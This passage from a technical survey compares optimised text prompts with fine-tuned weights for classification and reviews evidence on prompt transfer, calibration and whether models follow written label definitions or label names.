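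How widely a rule applies may matter more for classification. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how optimised prompts for reasoning tasks grow longer and collect rules that fit only a few training examples. In a counting task, "list each item before giving the total" applies to every input, while an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables applies to very few. The method discards feedback that a language model judges too specific, and adds an instruction to use shorter or more general wording when a rewrite makes the prompt longer or narrower. On reasoning tests that differed from the training data, its accuracy was up to 11.8 points higher than that of an ordinary textual-gradient method.

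By this standard, the TREC rule is broad. It came from a question about one Japanese company, but it mentions neither Japan nor electronics, and it changes the answers to at least 5% of the test questions. A developer can check a new rule in the same way, by running the classifier with and without it on held-out examples and counting the wrong answers it corrects and the correct answers it makes wrong.

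## Text parameters compared with fine-tuned weights on the same tasks

The benchmarks in the previous section compared prompts with each other while the weights stayed fixed. Comparing text with weights requires the same task and, ideally, the same labelled examples for both. The best-known result of this kind comes from GEPA, the evolutionary search that averaged 85.4% on the eight classification datasets. It compares GEPA's prompts with reinforcement learning.

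### GEPA and reinforcement learning

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, optimise systems that contain one or more prompts, such as a program that writes a search query, reads the results and then composes an answer. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) keeps a pool of candidate systems, which at first holds only the original. It repeats four steps until its budget runs out:

1. It picks a candidate from the pool and one of that candidate's prompts.
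2. It runs the candidate on a few training examples and records the inputs, reasoning, outputs and scores. The record includes any text from the scoring program, such as an error message or a list of failed requirements.
3. A language model reads the record, diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt.
4. The new version runs on the same examples. If it scores higher, it joins the pool and GEPA scores it on a separate validation set.

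At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

The "Pareto" part of the name refers to how GEPA picks candidates in step 1. GEPA keeps every candidate that has the top score on at least one validation question, unless another candidate does at least as well on every question and better on some. It picks a candidate more often the more questions it leads on. Suppose one candidate answers nine of ten questions correctly, and another answers only three but is the only one to get the tenth right. GEPA can still pick the weaker candidate, while a search that always edits the best one would never return to it. On four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points over the original prompts, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best candidate.

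For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned the same model's weights with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GRPO runs the model several times on a task and adjusts its weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The main experiments used LoRA, and adjusting all the weights gave a similar result.

| Task | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
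| HoVer (finding evidence to verify a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| PUPA (delegating a request without exposing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA scored 6 points higher than reinforcement learning on average and 19 points higher on HotpotQA, but 6 points lower on AIME. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 trial runs per task. The often-quoted figure of 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. In total, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task, averaging about a sixth of the number used by reinforcement learning. Most of GEPA's runs only scored candidate prompts on the validation set.

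None of these tasks consists of assigning inputs to fixed classes, and two features of the experiment probably favour text more than a classification task would. First, the largest gains came from multi-step systems, where the record can be used to identify which step went wrong. On HotpotQA, for example, the optimised prompt included an instruction to use the second search to find whatever the first had missed. A classifier that returns a label leaves almost no record to learn from. Second, reinforcement learning uses only a score for each complete run, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses the correct label of every example. A prompt that beats GRPO on HotpotQA might therefore still lose to a fine-tuned classifier on a labelling task.

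### Replacing the classifiers of 24 papers

Šuppa and Kopčan tested labelling tasks. They screened 18,201 papers from four computational linguistics conference series, published between January 2024 and September 2026. Before seeing any results, they chose 24 papers whose methods pick a label, place an item on a scale or rank fixed candidates, including 15 picked as likely hard cases. They replaced each paper's predictor with the typed decision model Jev and kept the paper's test data, label definitions and metric as far as possible. This gave 46 English test sets from 23 of the papers.

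At first Jev received no labelled examples. It answered a question assembled from the paper's own prompt or annotation guidelines, with the label definitions quoted word for word. A result counted as a match if Jev scored higher than the paper's method or at most 0.5 points lower.

| Test sets | Jev matched the paper's method |
|---|---|
| All | 12 of 46 |
| Two possible labels | 5 of 6 |
| More than 300 possible labels | 0 of 5 |
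| Paper's method not trained on the paper's labels | 8 of 8 |
| Paper's method trained on the paper's labels | 4 of 38 |

Jev matched or beat four trained methods, but that count slightly overstates the result because two of them had learned from only a few examples. The other two had used the full training data. Jev tied one of these at 90.8 on labelling sentences in biomedical abstracts and beat the other by 0.6 points on sorting scientific texts by topic. After allowing for sampling error, Šuppa and Kopčan found that Jev was significantly better on 8 test sets and significantly worse on 30, with inconclusive results on the other 8.

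Jev's shortfall varied widely across test sets. On the median test set, it reached 86% of the paper's score, at a cost of $0.05 per 1,000 items. Jev outscored the paper's method, 79.0 to 70.2, at sorting research papers into 53 topics, where that method had few training examples. It scored lower at spotting unsafe life advice (78.4 against 96.5) and at choosing among 352 relations between people, places and things (54.1 against 89.1).

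Jev did worse on tasks with many possible answers. Its median share of the paper's score fell from 0.87 with up to ten answers to 0.61 with a hundred or more. The number of options alone does not explain such a large drop. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) gave Jev the same 600 user requests with different numbers of options, which had readable names such as "order checks". Its accuracy fell only from 99.0% with 5 options to 91.3% with 150. In one of the replaced papers, the task was to identify which of 737 catalogued cyberattack techniques a text described. Jev's first choice was right 44% to 55% of the time, compared with 73% to 77% for the trained method, which had seen examples of how the techniques appear in reports.

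Šuppa and Kopčan attributed 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls mainly to annotation conventions, 4 to large sets of opaque labels and 1 to coarse probabilities. The other 11 had other or unclear causes. A language model drafted these judgements and an author then changed 7 of the 34, so the counts are approximate. Šuppa and Kopčan also could not tell from a task's description whether a prompt would be enough. Some labels with elaborate guidelines were easy for Jev, and many without guidelines were hard.

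### Searching for questions whose answers separate the labels

The next experiment gave each approach 500 labelled training examples and a validation set of 376 to 1,000 more. It covered 13 configurations from 11 test sets on which Jev had fallen short, with one set of essays counted once for each of its three scoring rubrics. Jev's weights stayed fixed, so the labels could change only its questions and the numbers applied to its answers.

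Šuppa and Kopčan's search for better questions proposes new wordings in rounds, as described in the first section. It differs from GEPA mainly in how it scores them. GEPA counts how often the model picks the correct label. The search instead asks Jev each question about 400 training examples, then fits a logistic regression that predicts the correct label from the probabilities of all the options. The question's score is the regression's accuracy on held-out examples, or whatever other metric the paper used.

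A hypothetical case shows why it matters whether a search fits a regression before or after choosing a question. Suppose half of a help desk's tickets should go to a manager. With one question, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 on every such ticket and 0.05 on every other ticket. Both are below 0.5, so the model always picks "no" and is right half the time. A regression would put the cut-off between 0.05 and 0.30 and classify every ticket correctly. With a second question, the model is right 80% of the time, and adjusting its probabilities doesn't help. A search that scores the model's chosen labels keeps the second question, while a search that fits the regression before scoring keeps the first.

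Šuppa and Kopčan measure progress by the share of the gap closed:

gap closed = (new score − prompt-only score) / (paper's score − prompt-only score)

For unsafe life advice, the prompt-only score was 78.4 and the paper's score was 96.5. One search reached 94.1, closing 87% of the 18.1-point gap. On eight configurations chosen for their large gaps, standard GEPA closed a median of 35% of the gap when it searched over text and 40% when it could also change the program's structure. The new search closed 72%. A version of GEPA that added demonstrations and fitted class adjustments before scoring closed 66%, which was not significantly different from the new search's result. The demonstrations and fitting therefore seem to account for most of the improvement over standard GEPA.

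The selected questions can differ quite a bit from the annotation guidelines. In one task, the model must determine the time order of two events in a news report. Under the guidelines, annotators choose "vague" unless they are 80% confident of a specific relation, and the starting question included that rule. One search selected a much shorter question, which asks for the second event's position relative to the first and describes "vague" only as a position the text does not give. Together with the regression, this question raised the score from 54.4 to 62.4 and used 40% fewer input tokens.

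The 80% rule was no longer in the text, but the 42 numbers in the regression may have partly replaced it by changing how readily the classifier answers "vague". Numbers alone could have much of this effect, since adding a fitted bias for each class to the original, unchanged question had already raised the score to 60.0. Someone who read only the selected question would not learn how the classifier treats doubtful cases.

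These classifiers therefore belong with the mixed designs described earlier, in which text supplies the features and numeric weights combine them. The optimised questions still scored 3.4 to 26.2 points higher than the originals on validation data in all eight configurations when both fed the same kind of regression. In 6 of the 13 configurations, the selected questions also insert eight labelled training examples that resemble the input, so the classifier needs access to its training data when it runs.

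### What 500 labels achieved

Šuppa and Kopčan used the same labels to fine-tune encoders and to train a LoRA for Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. The gaps closed are medians over the 13 configurations, and the dollar costs are medians over the eight chosen for their large gaps.

| Method | Labels | Cost to build | Gap closed | Matched the paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration of the original question | 400 | $0.04 | 23% | 0 of 13 |
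| Optimised questions | 500 + validation | $1.66 | 72% | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 500 + validation | 0.37 GPU-hours | 59% | 3 of 13 |
| LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B | 500 + validation | 1.03 GPU-hours | 97% | 6 of 13 |

The 95% interval for the optimised questions runs from 41% to 97%, so their lead over the encoders in this table is weak evidence that they are better. Without one dataset on which encoder training was unstable, the encoders averaged 0.4 points higher than the optimised questions (90% interval −0.9 to 1.6). LoRA's lead over the optimised questions is better supported. It averaged 3.7 points higher (95% interval 2.6 to 5.1) and was significantly ahead on six configurations and behind on none.

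That comparison still involves two different models, since nobody outside TypeSafe can fine-tune Jev. A cleaner comparison uses Qwen3.8-27B for both methods, either answering the optimised questions with its original weights or classifying with the LoRA. The LoRA scored higher on all 13 configurations, by a median of 4.6 points, and the difference was significant on 8. On the news-event task, the LoRA scored 68.9 and the questions scored 45.3. The search had optimised the questions for Jev, so questions optimised for Qwen might have narrowed the difference.

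Both methods are cheap to build. The search cost $1.66, took about 11 minutes and required no GPU, though that price excludes writing the starting questions and developing the search. If an H100 GPU rents for $3 an hour, the LoRA costs about $3 to train. Writing the training code, finding a GPU with more than 56 GiB of memory, and running a 27-billion-weight model for as long as the classifier is in use are a larger burden than the training itself.

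The text classifiers still depended heavily on the number of labels. In the seven configurations whose questions did not include labelled examples, the gap closed fell from 57% with 400 labels to 10% with 100. The drop was smaller when the search used the full set of labels to choose the questions and only the regression was refitted on fewer. In that run, the gap closed was 75% with 400 labels and 61% with 100.

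Šuppa and Kopčan acknowledge that they developed the search over several rounds on eight of the configurations, including their test data, which could make those results too optimistic. They selected the other five by a fixed rule once the search was final. On those five, the optimised questions again closed a median of 72% of the gap, with a range from 33% to 106%, so the main figure does not appear to depend on tuning to the test data. They also treat the published scores as exact, although another training run might have scored differently. They tuned the trained models only lightly. LoRA had a single run per configuration and often performed best at the last point they checked, so longer training might increase its lead.

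Most tasks with an established classifier have far more than 500 labels. Rafe and Das compared Jev, which was given no labels, with classifiers trained on each benchmark's full training set. DeBERTa-v3-large is an encoder with fewer than half a billion weights.

| Test accuracy (%) | Jev, no labels | Logistic regression on embeddings | Fine-tuned DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (150 user requests) | 91.3 | 94.8 | 95.3 |
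| Banking77 (77 banking queries) | 82.1 | 93.7 | 95.0 |
| GoEmotions (6 emotions) | 60.4 | 67.7 | 75.6 |

Logistic regression on ready-made embeddings, one of the simplest trained classifiers, beat Jev on all three. But the fine-tuned encoder and Jev did not differ significantly on two social-science tasks: predicting whether a conversation will turn hostile and judging which speaker has more power.

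In the same experiments, two open decision models reached about 80% accuracy on another emotion dataset, while Jev reached 50%. Both open models had trained on that dataset's training examples. They did just as well on test texts that were not among those examples, so they had not simply memorised answers. Their advantage disappeared on GoEmotions, which neither had seen. They had apparently learned how the first dataset assigns its emotion labels, which did not make them better at recognising emotions in general.

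### Graded answers

A trained classifier returns a finely graded probability for every class, and some applications depend on those gradations. The usual measure of their quality is *expected calibration error*, which is calculated by grouping predictions by confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and averaging the differences. If a group has an average confidence of 0.9 but only 70% of its predictions are right, its error is 0.2.

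*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found Jev's probabilities for choices well calibrated overall, though slightly too high on 20 of 22 datasets. Calibration varied widely between tasks. Rafe and Das measured errors of 0.03 on a workflow benchmark and on CLINC150, but 0.25 on four social-science tasks combined. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) reports that no model it tested, including Jev, gave probabilities that matched human judgements of whether a document was relevant to a search. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) points out that calibration on the developer's training texts may not carry over to other texts.

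Labelled data can correct much of this. In Šuppa and Kopčan's experiments, one temperature fitted on 400 items lowered the calibration error from 0.206 to 0.048. But the temperature has to suit the task. Kev-9B, an open decision model, comes with a temperature that its developer fitted on questions with few options. On CLINC150, which has 150 options, that temperature raised the error from 0.051 to 0.377. Fine-tuned classifiers are also imperfectly calibrated, but DeBERTa's errors were lower than Jev's on Banking77 (0.022 against 0.073) and GoEmotions (0.110 against 0.203).

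A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence scores don't help separate safe answers from doubtful ones. For example, a model that is right 73% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.73 is perfectly calibrated. Jev had almost the same calibration error on CLINC150 as on the workflow benchmark, but its confidence scores were much more useful on CLINC150. If a developer accepts only Jev's most confident answers and tolerates a 5% error rate, Jev can handle 93% of the CLINC150 requests but only 13% of the workflow decisions.

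Jev also rounds every probability to two decimals, which completely broke the method in one of the 24 papers. That paper's assistant acts when a request has one plausible meaning and asks for clarification when it has a few. It uses *conformal prediction*, which turns probabilities into a set of candidates that should include the right one at a chosen rate, here 99%. The procedure takes a set of labelled requests, looks up the probability the model gave to the correct intent for each, and finds a cut-off that at least 99% of those probabilities reach. For a new request, it keeps every intent at or above the cut-off.

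On CLINC150, Jev's probability for the correct intent was 0.00 on 1.8% of the labelled requests. That exceeds the permitted 1%, so the cut-off had to be zero. Every intent meets that cut-off, so the assistant was left with all 150 intents on every request, even though Jev's top choice was right 92.6% of the time. The fine-tuned classifier in the paper narrowed 97.0% of requests to one intent. Microsoft-Decision-1, a typed decision model that, unlike Jev, does not round its probabilities to two decimals, narrowed 84.9%. Finer probabilities were not enough on every dataset, since the same model narrowed only 0.8% of requests to one intent on a set of airline queries.

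Rounding appears harmless for a plain confidence threshold. Rafe and Das rounded another model's probabilities to two decimals and found that it could still handle 42% of the workflow decisions at a 5% error rate. Rounding does damage when a method has to tell very small probabilities apart.

Ratings on a scale were another weak point. For essays by learners of English, Jev's total scores agreed poorly with the instructors'. Agreement was 20.6 on a kappa statistic (multiplied by 100) that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, compared with 69.1 for the paper's trained model. After the search, Jev nearly matched the trained model on the rubrics for content and language but remained 15 points behind on organisation. Labelled essays may have helped so much because the instructors' use of the scale is a kind of annotation convention.

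### Moving text to another model

A text parameter can in principle be used with any model that reads the language. This is useful when models change every few months and there are many to choose from; *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) mentions a public leaderboard with about 150 open models similar to Jev. But the classifier depends on both the text and the model that interprets it, so the main test is whether the improvement carries over to the new model.

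Cui and colleagues optimised prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then used them with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model. Haiku's average accuracy on eight datasets rose from 74.1% with the starting prompts to 82.9% with the Sonnet-optimised prompts. Prompts that Haiku had optimised for itself reached 82.4%, which was not significantly different. A developer could therefore pay for the stronger model once, while optimising the prompts. Both models come from the same company, and Cui and colleagues did not test whether prompts optimised with Haiku also work with Sonnet.

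Agrawal and colleagues tested whether optimised prompts transfer between model families. Prompts that GEPA had optimised with Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model, from 53.0 to 62.0. Optimising for GPT-4.1 Mini directly raised it to 65.2. About half of the transferred gain came from HotpotQA, and the gain on LiveBench-Math was only 1.1 points.

Šuppa and Kopčan gave the questions from one of their searches with Jev to four other typed decision models and to the plain language model Qwen3.8-27B. They measured the gap closed relative to each model's own prompt-only score.

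| Model | Gap closed with Jev's questions | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 75% | |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 77% | 20.3 |
| Clef-flash (Cloudflare) | 67% | 17.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (OpenAI) | 43% | 14.6 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 74% | 16.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65% | 22.2 |

The questions helped every model, but only their text carried over from one model to another. For each model, Šuppa and Kopčan refitted the logistic regression on the labelled examples and chose again among the candidate questions, so switching models still required labels. The models are also less varied than they appear, since both Clef models and Microsoft-Decision-1 started out as Qwen models. Luna, the only model in the table from a different developer's line, gained the least.

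Other transfers had mixed results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimised prompts between models on the task of judging whether one text follows from another, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts written for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped two other models, but less than they helped DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse than the starting prompt. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested 49 transfers on chess puzzles, of which 31 raised the receiving model's average score and 16 lowered it. The prompt optimised for Jev helped all seven other models, including stronger ones.

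The largest reported failure is in grammar correction. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a prompt optimised for Gemini slightly improved Claude's score, from 57.6 to 58.4. The same prompt cut the score of the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 50.7 to 23.6 because the model stopped correcting most errors. A prompt optimised for Qwen3-8B raised its score to 52.3.

These results make sense if an optimised prompt contains two kinds of sentences. Some state facts about the task, such as the TREC rule that questions about companies count as "human beings", and should help any model that can apply them. Others compensate for one model's tendencies. For example, "Correct only clear errors" may restrain a model that edits too much but stop one that edits too little from editing at all. *Surrogate Fidelity* gives a similar explanation for its finding that a prompt adapted to one model's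 failures generally does not fix another's.

*APO-DD* (2026), on sorting chat messages into separate conversations, fits this account. Its search optimised a prompt's task instructions and chat layout for Qwen3.5-9B. The optimised instructions, which explained how to decide which messages belong together, nearly always helped Gemma-4-12B too. The layout changes had consistently helped Qwen but mostly left Gemma below its starting score. The explanation remains a conjecture because no experiment here has sorted an optimised prompt's sentences into task facts and model-specific corrections and moved each group separately.

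### Moving weights to another model

Trained weights are tied more closely than text descriptions to the model that produced them. LoRA adds a learned matrix ΔW to an existing weight matrix W. If W has 4,096 rows and the corresponding matrix in another model has 5,120, ΔW cannot be added to it. According to *Cross-LoRA* (2025), when a provider withdraws or replaces a base model, its users have to retrain their LoRAs or discard them.

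Fine-tuned weights may not work on another model even if the matrices are the same size, because the same position in two matrices can play a different role. *ReLoRA* (2026) attached LoRAs trained on LLaMA3.1-8B to updated versions of the model, and each performed worse than it had on the original. A text prompt can also lose accuracy after a model update, but a person can read and repair it.

Researchers have developed ways to convert a LoRA for use with a different model. *Cross-LoRA* maps the main directions of one model's weight matrices to those of the other and uses this mapping to translate the LoRA's weight changes, ΔW, without any training data. *GRAFT* (2026) uses the old LoRA as a starting point for further training. It also describes an older method that trains a new LoRA to imitate the old one on synthetic examples. All three methods require access to the new model's weights,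 so they can't be used with Jev or other closed models.

Moving a fine-tuned classifier to another open model usually means training new weights on the same data. With the original 500 labelled examples, training a new LoRA takes about an hour, so the move takes little more work than the first training run. The examples are not always available. *GRAFT* notes that several of the datasets used to train the LoRAs it reuses were never released. A written rule can still be moved to a new model in that situation, but nobody can measure whether it works there without labelled examples.

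## Tests of whether the model applies the written definition

When a developer moves a written rule to a new model, the model can classify labelled examples accurately without applying the rule. The label's name, the definition and any demonstrations usually point to the same answer, so a model that ignores the definition of "billing" and relies only on the name will still classify most invoices correctly.

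Whether a model applies the written definition or relies on the label's name matters when the definition departs from the name's usual meaning. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives an example from political science, where a *codebook* is the set of definitions and rules that human coders follow. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A model that relied on the usual meaning of "protest" would agree with both codebooks on most events, but it would give supportive rallies the same label under both, so it would be wrong under one of them.

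Researchers can test which source a model uses by making the sources conflict. In the ticket example, the developer could swap the two definitions, so that the Enterprise refund rule is attached to the label "hold" and the other definition to "escalate". A model that applies the definitions should then answer "hold" when an Enterprise customer asks for a refund. If it still answers "escalate", it is relying on the label's name. Other tests replace the names with neutral ones such as A and B, delete the definitions, relabel the demonstrations, or list the same entries in a different order.

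### Early tests

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) compared good instructions with irrelevant and deliberately misleading ones. Models given a few labelled examples often learned as quickly with the bad instructions as with the good ones. Most of these experiments adjusted the models' weights, so training could make up for a bad instruction. They are therefore weak evidence about frozen models, which can be adapted to a task only through the text they are given.

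Halterman and Keith tested frozen models on real codebooks. In one test, they added a note to a category's definition saying that the category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant. They also added "And we also support elephants" to the document. The model should change its answer only when both additions are present. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models, did poorly on this test and also lost accuracy when the labels were neutral or swapped.

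The codebook for party manifestos states that the label for expanding welfare excludes education, which has its own label. Mistral-7B still labelled a sentence in favour of education funding "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)". In another experiment, Halterman and Keith removed parts of a codebook one after another. Once the examples and clarifications were gone, the score was higher with only the label names than with both names and definitions.

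Fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's F1 on reports of political violence in Pakistan from 0.53 to 0.82. But a model can improve its score either by learning to apply the codebook or by learning which labels the coders gave to which kinds of text, and F1 does not distinguish between the two.

### Reassigned definitions in three political datasets

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, distinguished between these possibilities on the same three datasets Halterman and Keith had prepared. They moved every definition to a different label without changing its wording, and repeated this with ten random rearrangements on 1,000 documents per dataset. Each prediction could match the label that now had the right definition, match the original label, match some other label, or be invalid. The table gives the averages for Mistral-7B without fine-tuning. The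 last column, added here for comparison, shows how often a label picked at random would match the reassigned definition.

| Dataset | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Other label | Invalid | Random match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports (8 labels) | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% | 12.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan (12 labels) | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% | 8.3% |
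| Party manifestos (49 labels) | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% | 2.0% |

Predictions matched the original label more often than the definition on all three datasets, and they followed the definition about as often as random choice would. On the violence reports, however, about two thirds of the predictions matched neither, so the label names alone don't explain the model's behavior. Mistral-7B is not very accurate on this dataset even with the codebook intact (its F1 is about 0.55), but the contradiction also seems to have contributed to the errors.

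Mishra and colleagues then trained LoRAs for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset and repeated the test. Accuracy under the normal codebook improved in all six combinations of model and dataset. Agreement with the original labels under the reassigned codebooks also rose in all six, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Definition adherence fell for both models on the protest reports. It rose reliably only for Llama on the manifestos, by 2.0 points.

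This is expected, because the original label is always correct in the training data and nothing rewards a model for checking the definition. If someone fine-tunes a classifier and later edits its written policy, the model may keep applying the policy it was trained on, even with the new text in its prompt.

### Demonstrations can outweigh definitions

Old examples in the prompt can have the same effect. Mishra and colleagues gave the models the training examples most similar to each document, and varied the labels on those examples separately from the definitions.

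When every definition was moved to a new label but the demonstrations kept their old labels, Mistral-7B almost never followed the definitions. Its F1 score against the new labels was 0.021–0.025. Relabelling the same demonstrations to agree with the definitions raised the score to 0.485–0.704. Llama-3.3-70B, which is about ten times as large, changed in the same direction in a smaller test.

The reverse experiment swapped just two labels in the demonstrations, such as "protest" and "rally", and left the definitions correct. Adding the correct codebook to the prompt recovered between 0.005 and 0.048 of F1 in five of six comparisons and reduced F1 by 0.028 in the sixth. The wrong examples therefore had a larger effect on the answers than the correct definitions, which should have counteracted them.

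Demonstrations may have this influence without teaching the model a rule. A simple vote among the labels of the retrieved examples, with no language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral-7B gained from the examples on the manifestos and violence reports. If most of the similar examples have the same label, copying it is usually enough. A developer who changes a definition should therefore relabel or remove the examples that followed the old one, including any that the system retrieves automatically.

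### Larger and newer models

Most of these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Llama-3.3-70B followed reassigned definitions more often than they did on two datasets, the protest reports and the violence reports. It followed the new definition in 24.5% of cases on each, but kept the original label in 57.0% of cases on the protest reports and 45.0% on the violence reports. On the manifestos it never followed the new definition. This test used only 200 documents and one rearrangement per dataset, so the exact figures are uncertain.

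Current frontier models are much better at applying a new meaning for a word. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 1,244 human-written questions in which the prompt redefines a word and the answer depends on the new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the redefinition on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. Without the redefinition, the two OpenAI models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so their answers depended on the redefinition and not on a guess that the question was a trick.

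These questions are simpler than a codebook because each redefines only one word, while Mishra and colleagues' prompts contain up to 49 definitions that all contradict their labels. Even so, given these results, we can't safely assume that a frontier model would behave like Mistral-7B.

Wu and Xiao also tested whether models use the content of a definition or just benefit from having more text. They wrote questions about an invented company vocabulary in which some common words had special meanings. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 70% correctly without definitions and 97% with them. When it first wrote its own explanation of each term from general knowledge, it answered 71% correctly, so the improvement came from the information in the supplied definitions. Commercial contracts were harder, and supplying the definition corrected only about half of the errors there.

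### PolicyBench and option-label bias

The issue is more pressing for typed decision models because their interface has separate fields for an option's name and its definition, so a developer would reasonably expect the definition to set the rule and the name to serve only as an identifier. Azizi and colleagues call a model's tendency to follow the name over the definition *option-label bias*. They first measured it on three ordinary classification tasks, one on film reviews and two on whether one text follows from another. The table compares the open models laya-typed-decisions (LAYA here) and VON.

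| What the request contains | LAYA accuracy | VON accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class names and definitions | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Class names only | 85.6% | 51.0% |
| Definitions only, with options named A, B and so on | 79.7% | 85.1% |
| Neither | 56.9% | 51.0% |
| Each definition under another class's name | 13.6% | 85.1% |

Deleting every definition barely changed LAYA's accuracy. That result alone could mean that the definitions were redundant, since "positive" hardly needs explaining as a label for a film review. The last row shows that LAYA gives more weight to the name than to the definition. When the two disagreed, it chose the option with the familiar name, and its accuracy fell far below the level it reached with no information. LAYA can still use the definitions, which raised its accuracy from 56.9% to 79.7% when the names were neutral (third row).

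PolicyBench, a synthetic test that Azizi and colleagues built, removes the redundancy between an option's name and its definition. A program generates support tickets with known attributes, and each of seven policies specifies which tickets to escalate. The policies include single conditions and rules with "and", "or" or "not". The policy appears only in an option's definition, and the program calculates the right answer from the ticket's attributes, so there are no labelling errors. The name "escalate" doesn't indicate which tickets qualify, and a model given only the names scores close to 50%.

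The first version of the test had a flaw that is easy to reproduce in a real system. One option's definition was the policy, and the other's was "none of the above applies". Some models tended to choose whichever option had the more specific definition. The main version therefore spells out both sides, and gives these results:

| Accuracy on PolicyBench | Options named "escalate" and "hold" | Options named A and B | Names swapped |
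|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA (laya-typed-decisions) | 74.2% | 89.3% | 83.6% |
| LAYA (laya) | 79.1% | 86.9% | 53.0% |
| VON | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scoring label strings | 78.9% | 90.9% | 83.5% |
| Mistral-7B, scoring label strings | 72.3% | 87.7% | 86.7% |

For laya-typed-decisions, replacing sensible names with A and B raised accuracy by 15.11 percentage points. Even swapped names worked better than sensible ones, so the model was not simply matching a name to the ticket. Azizi and colleagues found that meaningful names made its answers depend less on the input. With "escalate" and "hold", it gave the same answer as it would for an empty ticket 63% of the time, compared with 52% for A and B. Swapped names had the opposite effect on the other LAYA checkpoint in the table, so the effect of a particular name is hard to predict.

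*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests Jev, which Azizi and colleagues did not test. Sun and colleagues used 1,200 yes/no decisions about invoices, security alerts, customer conversations and the logs of AI agents, and swapped the definitions of the two options. A model that applies the definitions would choose the same definition before and after the swap. With options named "yes" and "no", Jev switched to the other definition on 32.5% of questions, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) fell from 71.3% to 51.6%. With options named 0 and 1, it switched on only 2.1%, not much more than the 1.3% of answers that changed when Sun and colleagues sent identical requests twice. Another model, laya-typed-decisions, switched on 76.9% of questions with "yes" and "no" and 6.5% with 0 and 1.

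Random strings such as "xg6a6" worked about as well as 0 and 1, so the problem comes from names with a strong meaning of their own. "Yes" and "no", probably the names developers would most naturally choose, were among the worst.

### Decision head or prompt rendering

Azizi and colleagues report that Sun and colleagues attribute the effect to the *decision head*, the part of a typed decision model that scores the options instead of generating text. Azizi and colleagues give two reasons to suspect another cause. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B are ordinary language models with no such head, yet renaming the options improved their results by 12 and 15 points. The code of the open models also suggests a simpler cause. LAYA includes each option's name, a colon and the definition in the model's input, while VON includes only the definition and uses the name afterwards to report the answer.

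A test of this explanation changed only the line of code that controls whether the model's input includes the option names, and left the weights unaltered. With the names removed from LAYA's input, all three LAYA checkpoints gave exactly the same answers whatever the options were called. VON acquired the bias when the names were added to its input, and its accuracy with swapped names on the ordinary classification tasks dropped from 85.1% to 22.8%.

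This is strong evidence that the *prompt rendering*, the way a program writes the request into the model's input, determines whether the bias can occur in these systems, but it does not show how large the bias will be. In the current version of their paper, Sun and colleagues suggest a narrower explanation that involves the head. LAYA takes its score from one marker at each option, while another open model, Open-Jev, averages over all the words of the option, which may dilute a one-word name. Open-Jev switched definitions on 19.5% of the yes/no questions, about a quarter as often as LAYA. But the two models also have different base networks, and Open-Jev was much less accurate from the start, so it may have favoured one definition regardless of the input. The two explanations are compatible, and nobody outside TypeSafe can check either one for Jev.

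Leaving the names out raised laya-typed-decisions' score from 74.2% to 89.1% on PolicyBench but lowered it from 84.9% to 80.7% on the classification tasks, where the names were informative. VON, which never receives the names, returns 50% for each of two options if the definitions are missing. In Sun and colleagues' tests, replacing the original names with neutral letters cut LAYA's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8% on questions with three to sixteen options. Neutral names therefore suit rules that nobody could guess from the label, such as an escalation policy, better than classes whose names already explain them.

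### A test that takes two calls

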